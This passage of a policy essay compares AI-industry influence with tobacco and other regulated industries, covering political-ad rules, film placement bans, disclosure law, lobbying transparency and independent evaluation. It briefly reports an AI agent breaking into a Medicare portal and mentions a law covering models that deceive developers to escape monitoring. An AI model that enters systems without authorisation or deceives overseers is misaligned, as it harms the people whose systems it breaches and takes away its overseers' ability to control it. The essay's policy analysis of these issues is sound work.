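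Few Europeans have seen these labels on the largest platforms, because Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts before the rules fully applied in October 2025. *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025) gave Meta's reason as an "untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty". Google also deleted seven years of records of European political adverts, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025). The law was meant to show people who was paying for political messages, but in the short run it left researchers with less information.

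EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* describes a Hungarian study that found political adverts still running on both companies' platforms after the ban, many from the ruling party and its allies and often without a political label. But Hungarian fact-checkers cited by the University of Technology Sydney (2026) thought the ban had done more good than harm because it disrupted the propaganda of the ruling party, which had spent €5.4 million on political advertising during the 2024 European elections.

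The regulation places modest duties on charities and campaign groups, but the platforms' response to it has hurt them badly. Calabrese reports that Facebook froze some groups' campaigns. Groups have learned to write "celebrate women's rights" instead of "support women's rights", and some advertise branded merchandise because they cannot advertise their policies. Some say they may have to lay off staff if they cannot raise money online.

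AI companies have an advantage under this arrangement. They can still buy commercial adverts, such as one in which a chatbot helps a farmer, while a group that wants stricter enforcement of the AI Act cannot buy an advert saying so on the same platform. Google and Meta decide which adverts count as political, and both are AI companies themselves. Meta's definition is broader than the law's. The effect on critics of AI is the same as if the two companies had left the market to silence them, though nothing suggests that this was their reason.

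The regulation might still work better with time. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a pilot version of a public archive opened on October 12, 2026. The archive will record who paid for each online advert, how much they spent and where the money came from. But it will be of limited use if the largest platforms have no adverts to put in it.

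### The ban on paid cigarettes in films

In 1998 the main American tobacco companies settled with 46 states. *Impact of Smoking in Movies on Youth Smoking Levels* (2012) quotes the settlement's clause on films, which forbids the companies to give "any payment or other consideration" to get a tobacco product into a film, television programme, live performance or video game. Morgenstern and colleagues measured smoking in 2,134 popular films from 1988 to 2011 and found large changes after the ban.

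| | 1999 | 2000 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with any smoking | 79% | 80% | 41% |
| Smoking scenes by characters, in films with smoking | 7.8 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Average length of such a scene | 81 seconds | 19 seconds | About 19 seconds |

The fall in the length of scenes is almost too sharp to be an effect of the ban. Films take one or two years to make, so a ban's effect should spread over several years, but nearly all of the drop came in one. A change in how the coders timed scenes could produce the same pattern, although the same two people did the coding for most of the period. An earlier count, reported by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, instead found that tobacco's average time on screen in top PG-13 films rose from 53 seconds in 1996 and 1997 to 81 seconds in 1999 and 2000.

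Comparing tobacco with alcohol strengthens the case that the ban worked. Bergamini, Demidenko and Sargent counted brands in top films from 1996 to 2009, in a 2013 study summarised by Social Work Today. Appearances of tobacco brands fell by 7 percent each year after the settlement, then levelled off at 22 a year. Alcohol companies had only their own voluntary code, and their brands' appearances in youth-rated films rose from 80 to 145 a year. The tobacco industry's voluntary code had prohibited paid placement for about a decade before the settlement, but the steep decline came only when outsiders could enforce the ban.

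Films still show smoking. Adibah, Page and colleagues (2025), in *Tobacco in Films*, found tobacco in 51 percent of the top films of 2024, up from 41 percent in 2023. About a quarter of the appearances came from 13 biographical films and re-releases, such as a film about Bob Dylan. A ban on payment removes the sponsor's influence but leaves directors free to show what they like, which is a reasonable aim for AI too.

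Tobacco promotion also shifted to other channels. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Two New Studies Confirm Tobacco…* reports that spending on tobacco advertising in magazines with many young readers rose by a third, to $119.9 million, between the first nine months of 1998 and the same months of 1999. Smokefree Media's *No tobacco brand display* notes that the settlement does not bind foreign companies that license American brands.

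It also does not bind e-cigarette makers. Wakefield and colleagues found that Ploom held parties for the people who choose props for films and lent them devices. By 2017, a marketing manager at Ploom's successor usually turned down paid placements because she could get placements for free.

An equivalent ban for AI would be hard to write because a favourable view of AI can't be identified as objectively as a cigarette on screen. A ban on paying for any film about AI would block films by safety groups, such as *Slaughterbots*, as well as Google's. Forbidding hidden payments, or requiring sponsors to disclose any right to approve a script, would be more practical. Free help would need to count as payment, since an AI company can offer a filmmaker expert advice or computing power as easily as Ploom lent its devices.

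The states also had leverage over tobacco companies that nobody yet has over AI companies. They had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the tobacco companies accepted limits on their marketing partly to end those lawsuits. No state has had to pay comparable costs for harm from AI.

The settlement also required the companies to publish internal documents from the litigation, which gave historians much of their evidence. A state that sues an AI company could ask for the same. Some of the documents might explain how to defeat a safeguard or build a weapon. An independent reviewer should remove those parts, because a company that edits its own archive can also remove embarrassing material.

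### What free-speech law allows

The tobacco companies agreed to the film ban in a contract. A law with the same effect might not have survived in court. In 2001 the US Supreme Court struck down much of a Massachusetts rule against tobacco adverts near schools, partly because it restricted speech too broadly.

American law protects political messages more strongly than product adverts. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not limit what corporations spend independently on political speech. A law that stopped AI companies from paying for adverts against regulation would almost certainly be struck down. But eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that make sponsors identify themselves, which is why American reformers concentrate on disclosure.

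The US Supreme Court has limited states' power to make groups disclose their members and donors. In 1958 it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had suffered reprisals. In 2021 it struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. An engineer at an AI company who donates to a group that wants to restrain the company could also fear losing their job if the donation were disclosed.

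Arizona voters approved a law in 2022 that requires groups spending heavily on campaign messages to name the original source of any contribution above $5,000, even if the money has passed through several organisations. The threshold is meant to protect small donors. A federal version would reveal many of the large donors behind both Public First Action and the groups that oppose it. It would do less about influencers who discuss AI without mentioning a candidate, because the law covers election campaigns.

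### Keeping officials at a distance

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, to make those meetings transparent, and to refuse partnerships. More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, though the United States has not ratified it.

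Nobody has isolated the article's effect, because countries adopted it alongside tobacco taxes and advertising bans. Many have applied it unevenly. In 2016 the European Ombudsman criticised the European Commission because departments other than health did not routinely publish their meetings with tobacco lobbyists. The same problem would be larger for AI, because AI companies deal with ministries of defence, trade and industry as well as with their regulators.

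The treaty's guidelines assume that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health. That assumption is fair for cigarettes, which kill people when used as intended, but AI has many good uses. Governments also need information that AI companies have. For example, an official who refused to meet OpenAI could not ask the company how its agent had broken into a Medicare portal.

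Publishing contacts between AI companies and officials would be more useful than preventing them. The public learned what was in OpenAI's paper on the AI Act nine months after officials received it. If officials had to publish such papers within two weeks, critics could reply while the legislation was still open to change. The same rule should cover papers from safety groups and charities.

Birhane and colleagues want to adapt several lessons from tobacco. They point to binding rules for dealings between government and industry, protection of research from undue influence, and independent audits funded well enough to publicise their results. They also propose conflict-of-interest declarations in rule-making, at major conferences and in scientific journals. Birhane's laboratory already discloses its funders.

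They admit that such safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is under way, because the officials who would have to approve them may already be too close to the industry. In that case, they recommend protests, lawsuits and coalitions. Conflict-of-interest declarations are the easiest of their proposals to start, since a journal or conference can require them without waiting for a government.

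### Paying for research without controlling it

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the car and engine makers it regulates each provide about half of the institute's core funding. Independent committees choose the researchers and review their work, and the institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them.

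Its best-known test came in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute obtained the original data and had a new team reanalyse them, and in 2000 the team confirmed the link. The result supported stricter rules, but car makers had helped to pay for the reanalysis and could not easily dismiss it as the work of activists.

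Car makers had a reason to accept such terms because American law required them to show that their emission controls did not create an unreasonable risk to health. AI companies face no such general duty, so they have less to gain from paying for research they cannot control. In 2023, several of them and a group of philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, but the US government did not provide half the money. The fund is also small compared with what Leading the Future received from its main donors.

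A pooled fund would also need guaranteed access to AI models, because a company can end a study by closing the researchers' account. The funding agreement should therefore guarantee access for the whole study as well as the right to publish.

Editorial charters are meant to separate funding from editorial control. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it accepted an outside committee with the power to approve the hiring and firing of top editors. About four months after the sale, the managing editor resigned, and the committee complained that it had been told too late to do its job. OpenAI has not named even such a committee for TBPN. A serious charter would give outsiders a veto and require the company to tell them before a senior presenter left.

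### Whistleblowers, incidents and evaluators

Employees often know about misconduct first, but they need a reason to risk their careers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

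California's SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation, mainly those who work on serious safety risks. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but it offers no reward for reporting. An economist who thought a company was suppressing research on unemployment would probably have to rely on other laws.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach to tell Australia about it. But the law's definition of loss of control requires death or injury, so it would probably not have covered the breach even in California. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A broader law could cover any unauthorised entry into somebody else's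 computers.

Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to confidentially report mistakes that did not cause an accident to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The programme has collected more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since then, though better aircraft and training also contributed. AI companies might disclose more under a similar arrangement, but unlike pilots, they could help competitors or frighten investors by reporting their mistakes.

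Outside evaluation works better when the company being evaluated does not choose and pay the evaluator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

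An AI regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and assign evaluators in the same way. But few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of their staff come from the companies or hope to work there. Rechecking would also be harder, because two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two auditors can measure the same chimney and compare readings. The regulator could still check whether the evaluator saw all the relevant tests, and whether the company's redactions removed anything that would have changed the conclusion.
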